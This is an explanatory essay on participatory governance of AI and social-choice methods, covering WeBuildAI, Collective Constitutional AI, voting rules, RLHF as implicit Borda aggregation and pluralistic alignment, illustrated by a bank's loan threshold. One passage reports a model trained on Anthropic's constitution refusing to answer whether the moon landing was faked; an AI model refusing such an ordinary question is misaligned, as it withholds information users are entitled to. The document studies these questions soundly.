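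| 4. Initiate | Starts automatically when a stated condition occurs, and binds the leaders | A new panel meets whenever the bank replaces its model |
| 5. Metagovernance | Also decides when and how such processes take place | Democratic bodies decide how often to review the threshold and how to choose the panel |

Up to level 3, managers still choose when to consult the panel and what to ask it. If they ask only about the wording of refusal letters, even a binding answer will not change the threshold. An organisation can use different levels for different decisions, or make a result binding for a fixed period, such as two years.

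Ovadya and colleagues warn that giving stakeholders binding power can commit an organisation to a poor decision if the participants are uninformed, unrepresentative or easy to manipulate. A panel choosing a loan threshold, for example, would be uninformed if it did not see how many defaults and wrongful refusals to expect. The case for handing over power is strongest when a decision harms outsiders who cannot easily avoid the harm, and when the harm is serious enough to justify the expense of the process. A loan threshold probably meets both conditions, at least if other lenders use similar scores.

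### WeBuildAI: stakeholders model their own judgements

Volunteers for 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, drive surplus food from shops and other donors across the city to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. On a busy day, a staff member who matches donations to recipients may handle more than 100 donations. Staff often chose recipients for convenience, and 20 percent of the recipient organisations got 70 percent of the donations. The non-profit wanted software to recommend recipients, so someone had to decide how much a recipient's need should count relative to the length of the drive.

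For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year working on this decision with 23 participants: three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. The researchers first used earlier interviews about fair allocation to draw up a list of eight factors, including travel time, the local poverty rate, the number of people an organisation served, and the time since its last donation.

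Each participant then chose which recipient should get a donation in 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients. A program used these choices to estimate how much weight the participant gave to each factor. Participants could also write their own rules by awarding points for each factor. The fifteen people who completed all the sessions saw where the model trained on their comparisons disagreed with their own rules, and chose the one that better represented their beliefs. Ten chose the trained model and five chose their own rules. One of these five chose his rules even though they matched only 76 percent of his later choices and the trained model matched 90 percent. He thought that policy should follow from principles, not from case-by-case decisions.

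When a donation arrives, each participant's model ranks all eligible recipients, and the software combines the rankings with a points-based voting rule. A staff member sees the top twelve, along with how each group of stakeholders ranked them, and makes the final choice.

Participants also decided how much each group's vote should count. All but one wanted the groups weighted differently. On average, they gave 46 percent of the vote to staff, 24 percent to recipient organisations, 19 percent to volunteers and 11 percent to donors. The researchers split each group's share evenly among its members, so one staff member had about five times the voting power of someone from a recipient organisation and eight times that of a donor. Participants justified giving staff the largest share by saying that staff understood the whole operation, but this also left nearly half of the power with the people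 who already made the decisions.

Lee and colleagues tested the combined model on 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality on a scale from 0, where every organisation receives the same number of donations, to 100, where one receives them all. The staff's decisions scored 68 and the model's scored 42. Under the model's decisions, the median poverty rate in recipient areas rose from 18.3 to 21.6 percent, and the median distance fell from 6.15 to 5.5 miles.

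Participation does not fully explain these results. Choosing recipients at random scored 32 for inequality, so almost any method that ignored staff habits would have spread donations more evenly. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence that participants' values had an effect, since neither random choice nor the staff's decisions favoured those areas. But the researchers did not compare the model with one that staff had built alone. They also left a field trial for later, so the results do not show whether staff would follow the model's recommendations.

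People also learned about each other's values through the process. One staff member had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but found that many did not. She suspected she had mostly heard from the ones who complained. One volunteer came to trust the organisation less when she saw how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food.

The answers also depended on how the researchers asked. Another staff member favoured recipients in poor areas when she wrote rules, but gave more weight to travel time when she compared pairs, because the pairs reminded her of real deliveries. If a bank asked a panel about its threshold, members might similarly say in general terms that wrongful refusals are terrible, but hesitate when they see how many more defaults a lower threshold would bring. Asking both ways and letting them reconsider would be sensible.

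### Collective Constitutional AI: the public proposes principles

Anthropic trains its Claude language models partly on a written list of principles called a constitution. The original list drew on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public to write an alternative. The researchers came from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit.

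The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who were representative of the country by age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants generally had to vote on at least 30 statements before they could add one. Altogether they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

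The researchers then turned these into a list they could use to train a model. They removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they considered irrelevant. For example, they dropped a demand that the AI report illegal activity, because the model had no means of doing so. This left 275 statements. Software sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns, and the researchers kept the statements that had the most support across both. They stopped at 95 distinct ideas because Anthropic's own constitution had 95. Finally, they merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

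Huang and colleagues trained one model on a constitution written by the public and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on making the AI accessible to people with disabilities. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias than the other on a test covering nine social categories, and did about as well in mathematics and language. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, this model explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other refused to answer. These results fit the differences between the constitutions, but the researchers had no direct measure of how well either model followed its principles.

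The process was weakest where people's values conflict. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to resolve clashes between principles. Most people can agree that an AI should be helpful and avoid harm, but they may disagree about how much risk of harm to accept for the sake of helpfulness. If a bank used this method, its customers would probably agree that it should lend fairly and avoid defaults, but the bank could adopt both principles and still treat a default as nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

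Selecting for agreement adds to the problem, since it removes the statements people disagree about most. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) observes that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. The researchers tried to guard against this by requiring support in both groups. If the groups supported a statement equally, it needed roughly 85 percent support in each to qualify. The requirement protects a minority large enough to form one of the groups, but it does little for people with an unusual need who are scattered across both.

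### What companies and governments did with the input

Ovadya and colleagues place Collective Constitutional AI at level 1, because it informed Anthropic without binding it. They report that Anthropic used one clause from the exercise to train a released model, so the public had some influence on a real product, though Anthropic chose the clause. With the same participants, website and votes, the exercise could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had published in advance its criteria for accepting or rejecting principles. A binding promise to adopt the results would have raised it to level 3.

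Other AI companies have run similar experiments, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which funded a set of projects on democratic input. Meta has held Community Forums on AI with members who are meant to represent the public, but these also only inform its decisions. Meta's Oversight Board has more power because it makes binding decisions about whether individual posts stay up, which Ovadya and colleagues put at level 4. But Meta can ignore the board's opinions on its broader policies, so this part of the board's work is at level 1. The board can correct Meta's treatment of one user more easily than it can change the rule, which is also the main weakness of appeals at a bank. Meta also did not design the board to represent its users.

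Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, notes that Helsinki and Amsterdam publish registers that describe the algorithms they use and let people give feedback. A resident can therefore find out that a system exists and object to it. Unless the city also commits to answering the feedback or acting on it, the register is level 1 at most.

### Value profiles that users choose and communities split

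WeBuildAI and Collective Constitutional AI each produce one set of rules for everyone. Mayer (2025), in *Infrastructuring Contestability*, proposes letting several sets coexist. A community would write a value profile, which is a machine-readable description of its values, rights and duties. A user could belong to several communities and choose which profiles to activate in each situation. The application would adapt its behaviour to those profiles and use published rules to settle conflicts between them.

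For example, a community concerned with fair commerce might write a rule that cancelling a subscription must not take more steps than signing up. If a user switched on the community's profile, an AI system would apply the rule whenever it designed a web page for her. Members who thought the profile too lax could split off and maintain a stricter version without first winning a vote, much as programmers can copy an open-source project and develop it differently. The public would help establish common limits for all profiles, drawn from human rights, law and widely accepted ethical norms.

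Mayer proposes this as a research programme and has not tested it. He expects several problems. Communities might harden into isolated camps, or large, well-funded ones might drown out the rest. Bad actors could infiltrate a community or write manipulative profiles, and users might struggle to manage so many choices.

The idea is most promising when a rule mainly affects the person who chooses it. Ovadya and colleagues similarly accept that people should usually make their own choices about AI, but want collective decisions where those choices have large effects on others. A borrower cannot switch on a profile with a threshold of 0.5 herself, because the bank would lose money if she defaulted. Splitting off into a new community would help her only if that community had money to lend.

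Mayer would use profiles differently in public institutions. A police department that used software to predict crime would have to publish its priorities, such as a weight of 10 for violent crime and 1 for minor offences. Others could then test a system against those priorities before the department bought it. A bank could also publish its nine-to-one ratio, and a charity could check whether the bank's decisions match it. The charity would still need another way to get the ratio changed.

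### What fixed categories leave out

People who help set the rules often have to work with categories someone else chose. In WeBuildAI, participants could decide how much a recipient's size should matter, but they could not consider what type of organisation it was. The researchers left this out because they feared it would prompt biased answers. They may well have been right, but a participant who disagreed could not express that by reweighting the other factors.

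*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) calls the general problem ontological flattening. It happens when developers turn a contested idea into a fixed technical category, discard the disagreement about it, and leave the people affected unable to reopen the question. Mushkani accepts that every system has to simplify, and considers this acceptable if the simplification is limited in scope, the developers record their reasons and known objections, and people can have the category revised.

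One of Mushkani's examples comes from a project to train an image generator to depict more inclusive public spaces. Over two years, people from 30 community organisations proposed 634 concepts. In workshops, these became six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. Participants then made 37,710 pairwise comparisons covering 13,462 images. To train the model, the developers converted these judgements into majority preferences. In tests, people preferred the new model's images to the original's more often than the reverse, although they frequently favoured neither.

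Majority voting removed some of what the participants had said from the training data. Suppose five people compare two pictures of a square at night. Three think the one with floodlights looks safer. The other two would feel watched there, and prefer the one with a busy café. The floodlit square wins, just as it would if all five had agreed. The training data doesn't show that two people objected or that they meant something different by safety.

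Neutral answers cause a similar problem. Someone who favours neither image may be undecided, think one is more accessible and the other more welcoming, or be unable to tell from a picture. The project recorded these answers, but a method trained on preferences between two images learns little from them. Photographs also leave out much of what people care about in a place, such as whether anyone maintains it and whether they feel they belong there. In a related project, people linked the inclusivity of a street to acceptance and belonging, but a model trained on their ratings could instead measure how attractive the street looked.

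Developers could keep more of this information by training on each criterion separately and reporting how many people were neutral or disagreed, as Mushkani suggests. But the community organisations would still need a right to revise the categories. They could look at the first images, point out that "safety" had come to mean bright lights, and have the developers split or reword the criterion before training the next version. For that to work, the developers would have to keep the 634 concepts and a record of how the workshops had merged them, and name someone who must answer requests for revision. The organisations would have more leverage if they could pause the release until their requests were answered.

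Workshop participants had already played a real part in choosing the six criteria, but a right to revise them still matters because people often notice what a category leaves out only after seeing it in use. A panel at the bank might see nothing wrong with the options "employed" and "unemployed" until a carer has to fill in the form.

Revision also has drawbacks. Splitting a criterion could mean repeating thousands of comparisons, and Mushkani warns that communities can tire of being consulted or end up doing unpaid work. Developers should also reject some requests. If residents wanted a model to treat the presence of marginalised people as a sign of danger, the developers should refuse, explain why and allow an appeal. Mushkani offers the examples, which come from a set of related projects, as illustrations. They show how disagreement can vanish, but do not test whether a right to revise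 would produce better systems.

### Legitimacy without power

In 1969, the American planner Sherry Arnstein described public participation as a ladder. At the bottom, officials manipulate citizens into supporting a plan. In the middle, they inform and consult people without giving them any power, which she called tokenism. Citizens share or control decisions only at the top. Critics of AI companies now use the term "participation-washing" for when a company invites people to take part so that its product looks legitimate.

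In *Beyond Participatory AI*, Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) argue that the problem remains even if the company means well. As long as developers can decide whom to invite and which suggestions to use, participants depend on their goodwill, like the subjects of a benevolent dictator. Pettit and other republican theorists call this domination. Maas and Moreno Inglés ask what participants can do if developers ignore them, and what others can do if developers never invite them. They add that participants can rarely reject a system altogether.

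By this standard, the participants in Collective Constitutional AI had no power, since they could do nothing if Anthropic set their principles aside. The participants in WeBuildAI had more influence over the design because their models went directly into the software, but 412 Food Rescue could still decide not to use it. An organisation that runs such an exercise should therefore not present the result as the public's decision.

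Advice can still be useful to the people who give it, especially if they can publish it. If a panel publicly recommends a threshold of 0.8, the bank has to explain why it prefers 0.9, and journalists or campaigners can use the difference to put pressure on it. A charity that joins a consultation should therefore make sure in advance that it can publish its advice and the bank's reply.

Maas and Moreno Inglés want participation to have "teeth", partly through law. The EU's AI Act mentions stakeholders but leaves companies much discretion. Its preamble says, for instance, that providers of AI systems should involve outside stakeholders "when relevant", and that deployers "could" involve them when assessing a system's impact. Under Maas and Moreno Inglés's proposal, the law would require each project to include an independent party trained in stakeholder involvement, who would advise on whom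 to invite and check that the developers took participants' views into account. Legislators would not list the groups to invite, because the right choice differs even between two hospitals in the same country. Developers would have to disclose what participants told them and how they used it, and participants could contest the developers' account.

Such a duty would address the complaint that companies consult people only when it suits them. It would not by itself let participants overrule a developer who had listened carefully and disagreed. Its effectiveness would also depend largely on who appointed and paid the independent party.

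A binding mandate goes further, but someone has to bear the cost of the decision. In the earlier example, a threshold of 0.75 would turn the bank's gain into a loss by its valuation, so a panel that imposed it might lead the bank to stop offering these loans. Ovadya and colleagues allow for this by exempting an organisation from decisions that are not feasible. Managers could abuse that exemption by calling every costly decision infeasible, so the bank and the panel would need to agree beforehand on a test of feasibility and on who applies it.

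Participants can set the rules without doing the technical work themselves. *Position: The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) favours citizen control in principle but suggests that in high-stakes fields, communities could set the values and goals while specialists handle the technical details. At the bank, the panel could decide that a default is four times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Analysts would then calculate the threshold, 0.8, and would have to tell the panel if flaws in the model required a different figure.

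Ownership is another source of power. Maas and Moreno Inglés point to cooperatives, in which workers or users jointly own and govern a digital platform. Mushkani and colleagues discuss data trusts, which manage data on a community's behalf, and the protocols that Māori groups in New Zealand have developed to control how others use their language data. A company that needs the data has to negotiate with its owners, who can refuse. But ownership does not help everyone a system affects. If a bank's savers owned it, they might vote for a high threshold to protect their deposits, and refused applicants would be no better off.

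The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that wide participation is worthwhile. In Maas and Moreno Inglés's summary, he argues that it takes time and money and may lead to worse decisions, and that AI systems seldom coerce people in ways that would justify it. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in modern societies cannot opt out of the AI systems used in fields such as finance and medicine. That is a good reason to give people a say over credit scoring, but a weaker reason to give them a say over an app they can delete. Even for credit scoring, it supports a representative panel more than a vote on every technical choice, and Maas and Moreno Inglés prefer representative groups to including everyone.

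### Who takes part and what they can discuss

Both completed exercises left out people with a stake in the result. For WeBuildAI, 412 Food Rescue emailed its contacts and the researchers followed up with those who replied. All but one of the participants were white, and none took part as a recipient of the donated food. The researchers explained that recipients seldom know how the food reaches them and that the organisation had no contact details for them. Staff at the food pantries and shelters spoke for them instead. A bank that recruited a panel from its customer list would similarly miss many of the people it had refused.

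Huang and colleagues chose their participants more systematically, but screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI because their pilot studies had produced poor data without this filter. People can be affected by a system without having heard of the technology, so the filter may have excluded some stakeholders. The researchers also could not balance the sample by race using the survey company's data.

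Choosing people by lot does not fully solve this problem. If a bank had refused a loan to 5 percent of adults in its area, a random panel of 40 would include about two of them. Few of the other 38 would have experienced the harm they were deciding about. The bank could reserve seats for refused applicants, which would make the panel better informed about refusals but less representative of the public. It would also need to pay panel members properly and hold meetings at times that suit them. Eight of the 23 participants in WeBuildAI dropped out after the early sessions because their schedules or jobs changed, even though the researchers paid them $10 an hour.

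Limiting which decisions stakeholders discuss can restrict their influence as much as limiting who is invited. Mushkani's *Voices in the Loop* analyses 131 projects in which stakeholders could influence an AI system. The projects were concentrated in a few countries, perhaps partly because the searches relied mainly on English and German sources. Stakeholders most often took part in defining the problem, evaluating the system or governing it, and less often in developing or training the model. A panel might therefore help to choose a bank's goals and later review its results, but have no say in between, when developers decide what counts as a bad loan.

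Mushkani and colleagues compared nine participatory projects and found that early involvement can expose cultural and ethical problems before they become hard to fix. Developers who consult people late have usually made the basic design decisions already. Before joining a panel, a charity should therefore ask to see the agenda and ask whether members can add to it. The agenda should include whether to automate lending at all.

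The charity also has to consider what it might give up by joining. If it helps choose a threshold of 0.8, campaigning against that threshold a year later will be awkward, and the bank can cite the charity's involvement when other critics object. Some groups should probably stay outside the process so that they remain free to challenge the result.

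## Turning disagreement into a decision rule

Stakeholders may still disagree about a bank's threshold after seeing all the evidence, but the bank has to give its next applicant an answer. If it waits for agreement, it keeps using its current threshold, so a deadlock benefits the people who prefer that threshold. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue that societies can function without shared objectives because people accept certain ways of resolving conflicts. The bank could resolve this conflict with an aggregation rule, which turns many people's differing judgements into one decision. People can disagree about the rule too, because different rules can produce different thresholds from the same judgements.

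### One hundred stakeholders

Suppose the bank asks 100 stakeholders what its threshold should be, and 48 want 0.9, 32 want 0.75 and 20 want 0.45. By the formula that links thresholds to harms, these groups consider a default nine times, three times and about 0.8 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, respectively. The threshold chosen from their answers determines whether the 300 applicants with a repayment probability of 0.8 get their loans.

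| Aggregation rule | Threshold | The 300 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular option | 0.9 | Refused |
| Median | 0.75 | Approved |
| Winner of pairwise votes | 0.75 | Approved |
| Mean of the thresholds | 0.762 | Approved |
| Mean of the harm ratios | 0.845 | Refused |

If each person prefers thresholds nearer their own, a threshold of 0.75 wins both pairwise votes, beating 0.9 by 52 votes to 48 and 0.45 by 80 to 20.

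Each rule reflects a view about which facts about people's opinions should count. Choosing the most popular option ignores the 52 people who think 0.9 is too high. The mean reflects how far apart people are, but it gives a threshold nobody asked for and depends on the units. If stakeholders state how bad a default is as a ratio instead of naming a threshold, the average is about 5.4, which gives a threshold of 0.845. The median gives the same threshold either way, because converting thresholds into ratios doesn't change their order.

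The median has weaknesses too. It would stay at 0.75 if the 20 people who want 0.45 wanted 0.1 instead, however strong their reasons. It would also jump to 0.9 if the bank replaced three of the people who want 0.75 with people who want 0.9, so whoever chooses the panel may decide the outcome.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* reports that no single method seems to be best in all situations. The bank should at least choose its rule before it collects opinions. Once the opinions are in, each camp will know which rule favours it and will probably find principled reasons to support that rule.

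### Misreporting

If the bank announces that it will use the mean, the 48 people who want 0.9 can gain by reporting 1.0. The mean rises from 0.762 to 0.81, and the bank refuses the 300 applicants, just as it would at 0.9. The 20 people who want 0.45 could respond by reporting 0, which would lower the mean to 0.72. If the 32 in the middle then reported about 0.84, the mean would return to 0.75. Nobody could then gain by changing their report, even though every report would be false. This balance depends on every group being equally strategic. If the bank's investors exaggerate and its refused applicants answer honestly, the mean shifts in the investors' favor.

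Averaging people's preferences can underrepresent minorities even when everyone reports honestly. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed a proposal to average people's moral preferences about self-driving cars. They modelled a majority and a minority that disagree about some cases. With honest reports, the minority won a smaller share of the disputed cases than its share of the population, and the shortfall grew as the groups disagreed more. When people reported strategically, a stable outcome did not always exist, but when one did, the majority won every dispute.

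The median resists this kind of manipulation. The 48 are already above it, so reporting 1.0 changes nothing, and reporting something lower could only pull it further from what they want. The same applies in reverse to the 20. This reasoning assumes that preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has one favourite threshold and likes others less the further they lie from it in either direction. A person may still mind a move upwards more than an equal move downwards.

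Someone whose preferences have two peaks could gain by lying. A debt adviser might think that the bank will pay for a hardship fund only if it lends very widely, and that without the fund it should be strict. She would rank 0.45 first, 0.9 second and 0.75 last. If 0.45 had no chance of being the median, she might report 0.9 to keep the median away from 0.75.

The bank can adjust the median by adding fixed votes to the real ones, without giving people with single-peaked preferences a reason to lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) describes this device, the economist Hervé Moulin's "phantom" voters. Five fixed votes at 0.45 would keep the median at 0.75 even if the three places on the panel went to different people. They would also tilt the result towards lending, so the bank would have to justify them as openly as it justifies the threshold.

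### When one number is not enough

A lending policy has more than one setting. Suppose stakeholders must choose among three plans. Plan A has a high threshold but ignores missed payments after two years. Plan B has a low threshold but counts missed payments for six years. Plan C falls between the two on both points but charges every borrower more interest.

| Stakeholders | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
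|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | A | B | C |
| 33 | B | C | A |
| 32 | C | A | B |

A beats B by 67 votes to 33, B beats C by 68 to 32, and C beats A by 65 to 35. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. It gives power to whoever sets the order of the votes, because the order determines the winner. If the bank puts A against B and then the winner against C, C wins. If it starts with B against C, A wins, and if it starts with A against C, B wins.

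The bank could avoid a vote on whole plans by taking the median for each setting. That works well if people's views on each setting are single-peaked and don't depend on the other settings. But a stakeholder may accept a low threshold only if missed payments count for six years. Taking separate medians could give her the low threshold without the six-year rule.

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty extends beyond pairwise voting. When there are at least three options, no procedure can turn every combination of individual rankings into a collective ranking without cycles while also meeting three conditions. First, if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must place it higher. Second, no single person's preferences may always prevail. Third, the collective ranking of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two.

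Arrow called the conditions "value judgments", and a bank can decide which to relax. If preferences are single-peaked, it can relax the requirement that the procedure handle every possible combination of rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes some evidence that discussion can bring people's preferences closer to that pattern, even if they continue to disagree. A panel that comes to see the dispute as a choice between more defaults and more wrongful refusals may find it easier to settle, even if no member changes sides.

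### Pooled preferences as a hidden vote

Developers of language models often combine people's preferences without holding a vote. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses and say which is better. The developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each response a score, and then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. The standard method assumes that people prefer response a to response b with probability

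exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b))),

where u is the score. It looks for the scores that best fit everyone's comparisons.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied hidden context, which is anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the training data. Examples are who is answering and what standard they are applying. They proved that when there is hidden context, preference learning ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the average probability that people prefer it to the alternatives.

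*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short version of the proof. When the scores fit the comparisons as well as possible, each response's predicted chance of beating a randomly drawn rival equals its actual chance. The predicted chance rises with the score, so the response with the better actual chance must have the higher score. The result assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every response. Real reward models calculate scores from shared features, which can lead them to score one response below another even when everyone prefers the first.

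Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Suppose 80 percent of users lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing this information, while the other 20 percent gain 10. Including it would bring an average gain of 1.2 units per user. But 80 percent of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so the chatbot learns to leave it out, even though the developers did not decide to put the convenience of wealthier students first.

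Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, even with more data, no method can always identify the option that is best on average from comparisons alone, because a comparison doesn't show how much someone cares. They add that serving whoever has the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous. But Borda count and average benefit rank the options the same way if the hidden context affects every option in a similar way.

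The Borda count tends to favour options that many people find acceptable, which may suit a divided group. In the loan example, each person could give 2 points to their favourite threshold, 1 to the next and 0 to the last. The compromise of 0.75 would win with 132 points, against 128 for 0.9 and 40 for 0.45. But if the 48 people who want 0.9 pretended to like 0.75 least, its total would fall to 84 and 0.9 would win.

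The bank could also change the result by adding 0.91 to the ballot. If it awards 3, 2, 1 and 0 points and everyone votes honestly, 0.9 now wins by 228 points to 184, because its supporters can rank 0.91 above 0.75 as well. Language models are prone to this problem because they generate many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues explain that the number of near-copies in the training data can therefore affect the scores. One remedy gives less weight to responses that closely resemble others, but someone has to define how similar they must be to lose weight.

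People who label training data can manipulate the outcome as well. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in the worst case, a single dishonest labeller can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature nobody really cares about. With k labellers, a method that gives nobody a reason to lie may achieve only 1/k of the best possible average benefit, since it may have to follow one labeller or consider only two options. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a cautious method based on the median of each estimated preference. It comes close to removing the incentive to lie, but only if the system can adjust each feature independently.

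### Keeping the disagreement visible

Siththaranjan and colleagues developed a method that predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. They tested it on comparisons in which some people had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labeling which was which. The response itself explained 89 percent of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on the helpfulness data, 77 percent with the harmlessness data, and 53 percent with both. Developers can use a drop like this to detect that people are applying different standards, and look into the dispute before training a model to settle it.

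People may also agree on more than their first choices suggest. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) examined 107 prompts, each with three annotators. For 79.4 percent of the prompts, at least two of the three accepted more than one response. A rule that picks a single winner hides this. The bank could similarly ask its stakeholders which thresholds they could accept. If 30 of the 48 who want 0.9 and all 20 who want 0.45 could accept 0.75, it would have the support of 82 people. That would justify choosing 0.75 better than a majority of 52 to 48 would, if people answered honestly.

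### Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes replacing the hidden vote with an open one that can change as people's values change. The system first learns a small set of measures that describe how people's preferences differ, and represents each person by the weights they give to those measures. For each decision, a language model proposes several options, a jury of these simulated people ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Anyone with access to the records can see how each juror voted and what a different rule would have chosen.

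Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes. In the loan example, it eliminates 0.45, and 0.75 wins by 52 to 48. Adding 0.91 would make no difference, because nobody ranks it first. Freedman chose the rule because it resists near-copies like this. But the rule can also eliminate a compromise too early. If 20 people ranked 0.75 first and 32 ranked 0.45 first, it would eliminate 0.75 and elect 0.9, although a majority would still prefer 0.75 to 0.9.

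To update the jury, the developers ask new people a few of the original questions and calculate only those people's weights, which takes much less computation than retraining the whole system. They can also drop older jurors. If the jury includes people from the last w rounds, and the population's values shift by at most d between rounds, out-of-date jurors add at most (w − 1)d/2 to the gap between the jury and the population. With five rounds, this limit is 2d. Keeping only the latest round would reduce their contribution to zero, but the smaller jury might represent the population less well.

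Freedman tested the idea on simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, whose values stood in for future changes. Their preferences depended on six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. The system estimated how much weight each person gave each concern from their comparisons of responses, and these estimates ranked pairs of new responses correctly 86 to 91 percent of the time. Juries of 30 then chose among ten responses to each of three questions, about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. Freedman compared four voting rules over 200 random draws of each jury.

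The four voting rules agreed on the most frequent winner in seven of nine cases when all the jurors came from one century, but in only one of three when the jury was split evenly between the centuries. On gender equality and marriage, instant runoff most often chose the response that the sixteenth-century jury preferred, while Borda count and a rule based on pairwise votes most often chose the twentieth-century jury's response. The choice of rule therefore mattered more when the jurors' values differed more. Chance also mattered, since the most frequent instant-runoff winner on marriage won in only 41 percent of the draws.

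These results illustrate how the system works but provide little evidence about real juries. Freedman chose the simulated people's values by hand, and acknowledges that three questions are too few for general conclusions. Another weakness is that the measures are fixed, so new jurors can only weight them differently. If people came to care about something outside these measures, the system could not represent it, and the bound on the jury's error would not account for it. A human juror could point out that a loan form has no category for carers, but a simulated one can only rank the options it receives. Freedman also warns that the appearance of democracy could hide unrepresentative results if the developers choose the jury, the questions and the voting rule without public input.

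### Different rules and lotteries

An organisation may not need one rule for everyone. Leibo and colleagues point out that behaviour suited to a comedy forum would be out of place in a corporate support forum. *AllotNet* (2026) makes a similar point about software that models moral judgements on humanitarian aid. Fitting a single score to judgements from many cultures could produce a rule that none of those cultures holds, so the model learns several sets of weights and chooses between them using recorded facts about the context.

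As with value profiles, different rules for loans are easiest to defend when a community bears the costs of its own choice. Members of two credit unions could reasonably choose different thresholds if each union's members share its losses and can move to the other. A bank that let each district vote on its own threshold would have a weaker case. If northern voters chose 0.75 and southern voters chose 0.9, then of two applicants with a repayment probability of 0.8, the bank would approve the northerner and refuse the southerner. The difference would be arbitrary to the southerner, who may have voted against the threshold and whose neighbours would not have paid for her default.

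Applicants can also face different rules even if no one decided they should. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, gave nine leading language models three workplace dilemmas and reworded each one without changing any morally relevant fact. The rewording alone shifted how often a model took a given action by as much as 99 percentage points. A bank that uses a language model to apply an agreed policy should test whether the model treats reworded versions of the same application alike.

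A lottery is another way to avoid declaring one side the winner. Halpern and colleagues describe maximal lotteries, which set the probabilities so that no alternative would beat the lottery on average in pairwise votes. For the three lending plans, plan A would have a 36 percent chance, plan B 30 percent and plan C 34 percent. If one option beats every other, as 0.75 does among the three thresholds, the lottery always picks it. A bank could fairly use a lottery to choose one plan for everyone for a year, but if it drew lots for each application, identical applicants could get different answers.

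### Minimum rights and vetoes

Some protections should not depend on the vote. They work best when they are few and precise. For example, a bank might guarantee that it will never use race in its decisions and that applicants can always correct their records. Such rights are fair to decision subjects because they protect everyone in the same position, including groups too small to win a vote.

A right can also limit the harm a rule may do. Of the applicants who would have repaid, the bank would refuse 42 percent at a threshold of 0.9 and 12 percent at 0.75. A guarantee that it will refuse no more than 20 percent of them would therefore rule out 0.9, even if the panel preferred it. But the 20 percent limit is itself a value choice, so someone has to justify it.

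A veto gives a minority more control but usually protects the existing rule. If any 20 stakeholders could block a change, supporters of the 0.9 threshold could keep it indefinitely. The bank could instead let representatives of refused applicants veto a higher threshold but not a lower one. Such a veto is fairest when the proposed change would mainly harm its holders and they have to give reasons for blocking it. It becomes arbitrary if the bank gives it to one group but not to another facing the same harm, or if its holders can trade it for unrelated favours.

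### Recorded dissent and review dates

If the bank adopts 0.75, it still has to answer the 48 people who wanted 0.9. It could publish the number who supported each threshold, the aggregation rule, the results that other rules would have given, and the losing side's reasons. Publishing this record would not create arbitrary differences between applicants, because they would all still face the same threshold. The record would not immediately help someone the bank has refused, but later challengers could start from the arguments in it.

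Dissenters should say what evidence would change their minds. Those who want a threshold of 0.9 might predict that more than 60 of the 300 applicants with a score of 0.8 will default. If 90 default, the true repayment rate for this group is 70 percent, and the bank should refuse them even at a threshold of 0.75. The bank would then need to correct its model, not its view of how bad a default is. If only 60 default and the dissenters still want 0.9, the disagreement is about values.

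A fixed review date gives those who disagree with the threshold another chance to make their case. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that no technical design can permanently settle conflicts of value, so institutions need ongoing processes for affected communities to contest and reshape decisions. The bank should say in advance what happens if the review is late, because if the old threshold stays in force, its supporters can keep it by delaying the review.

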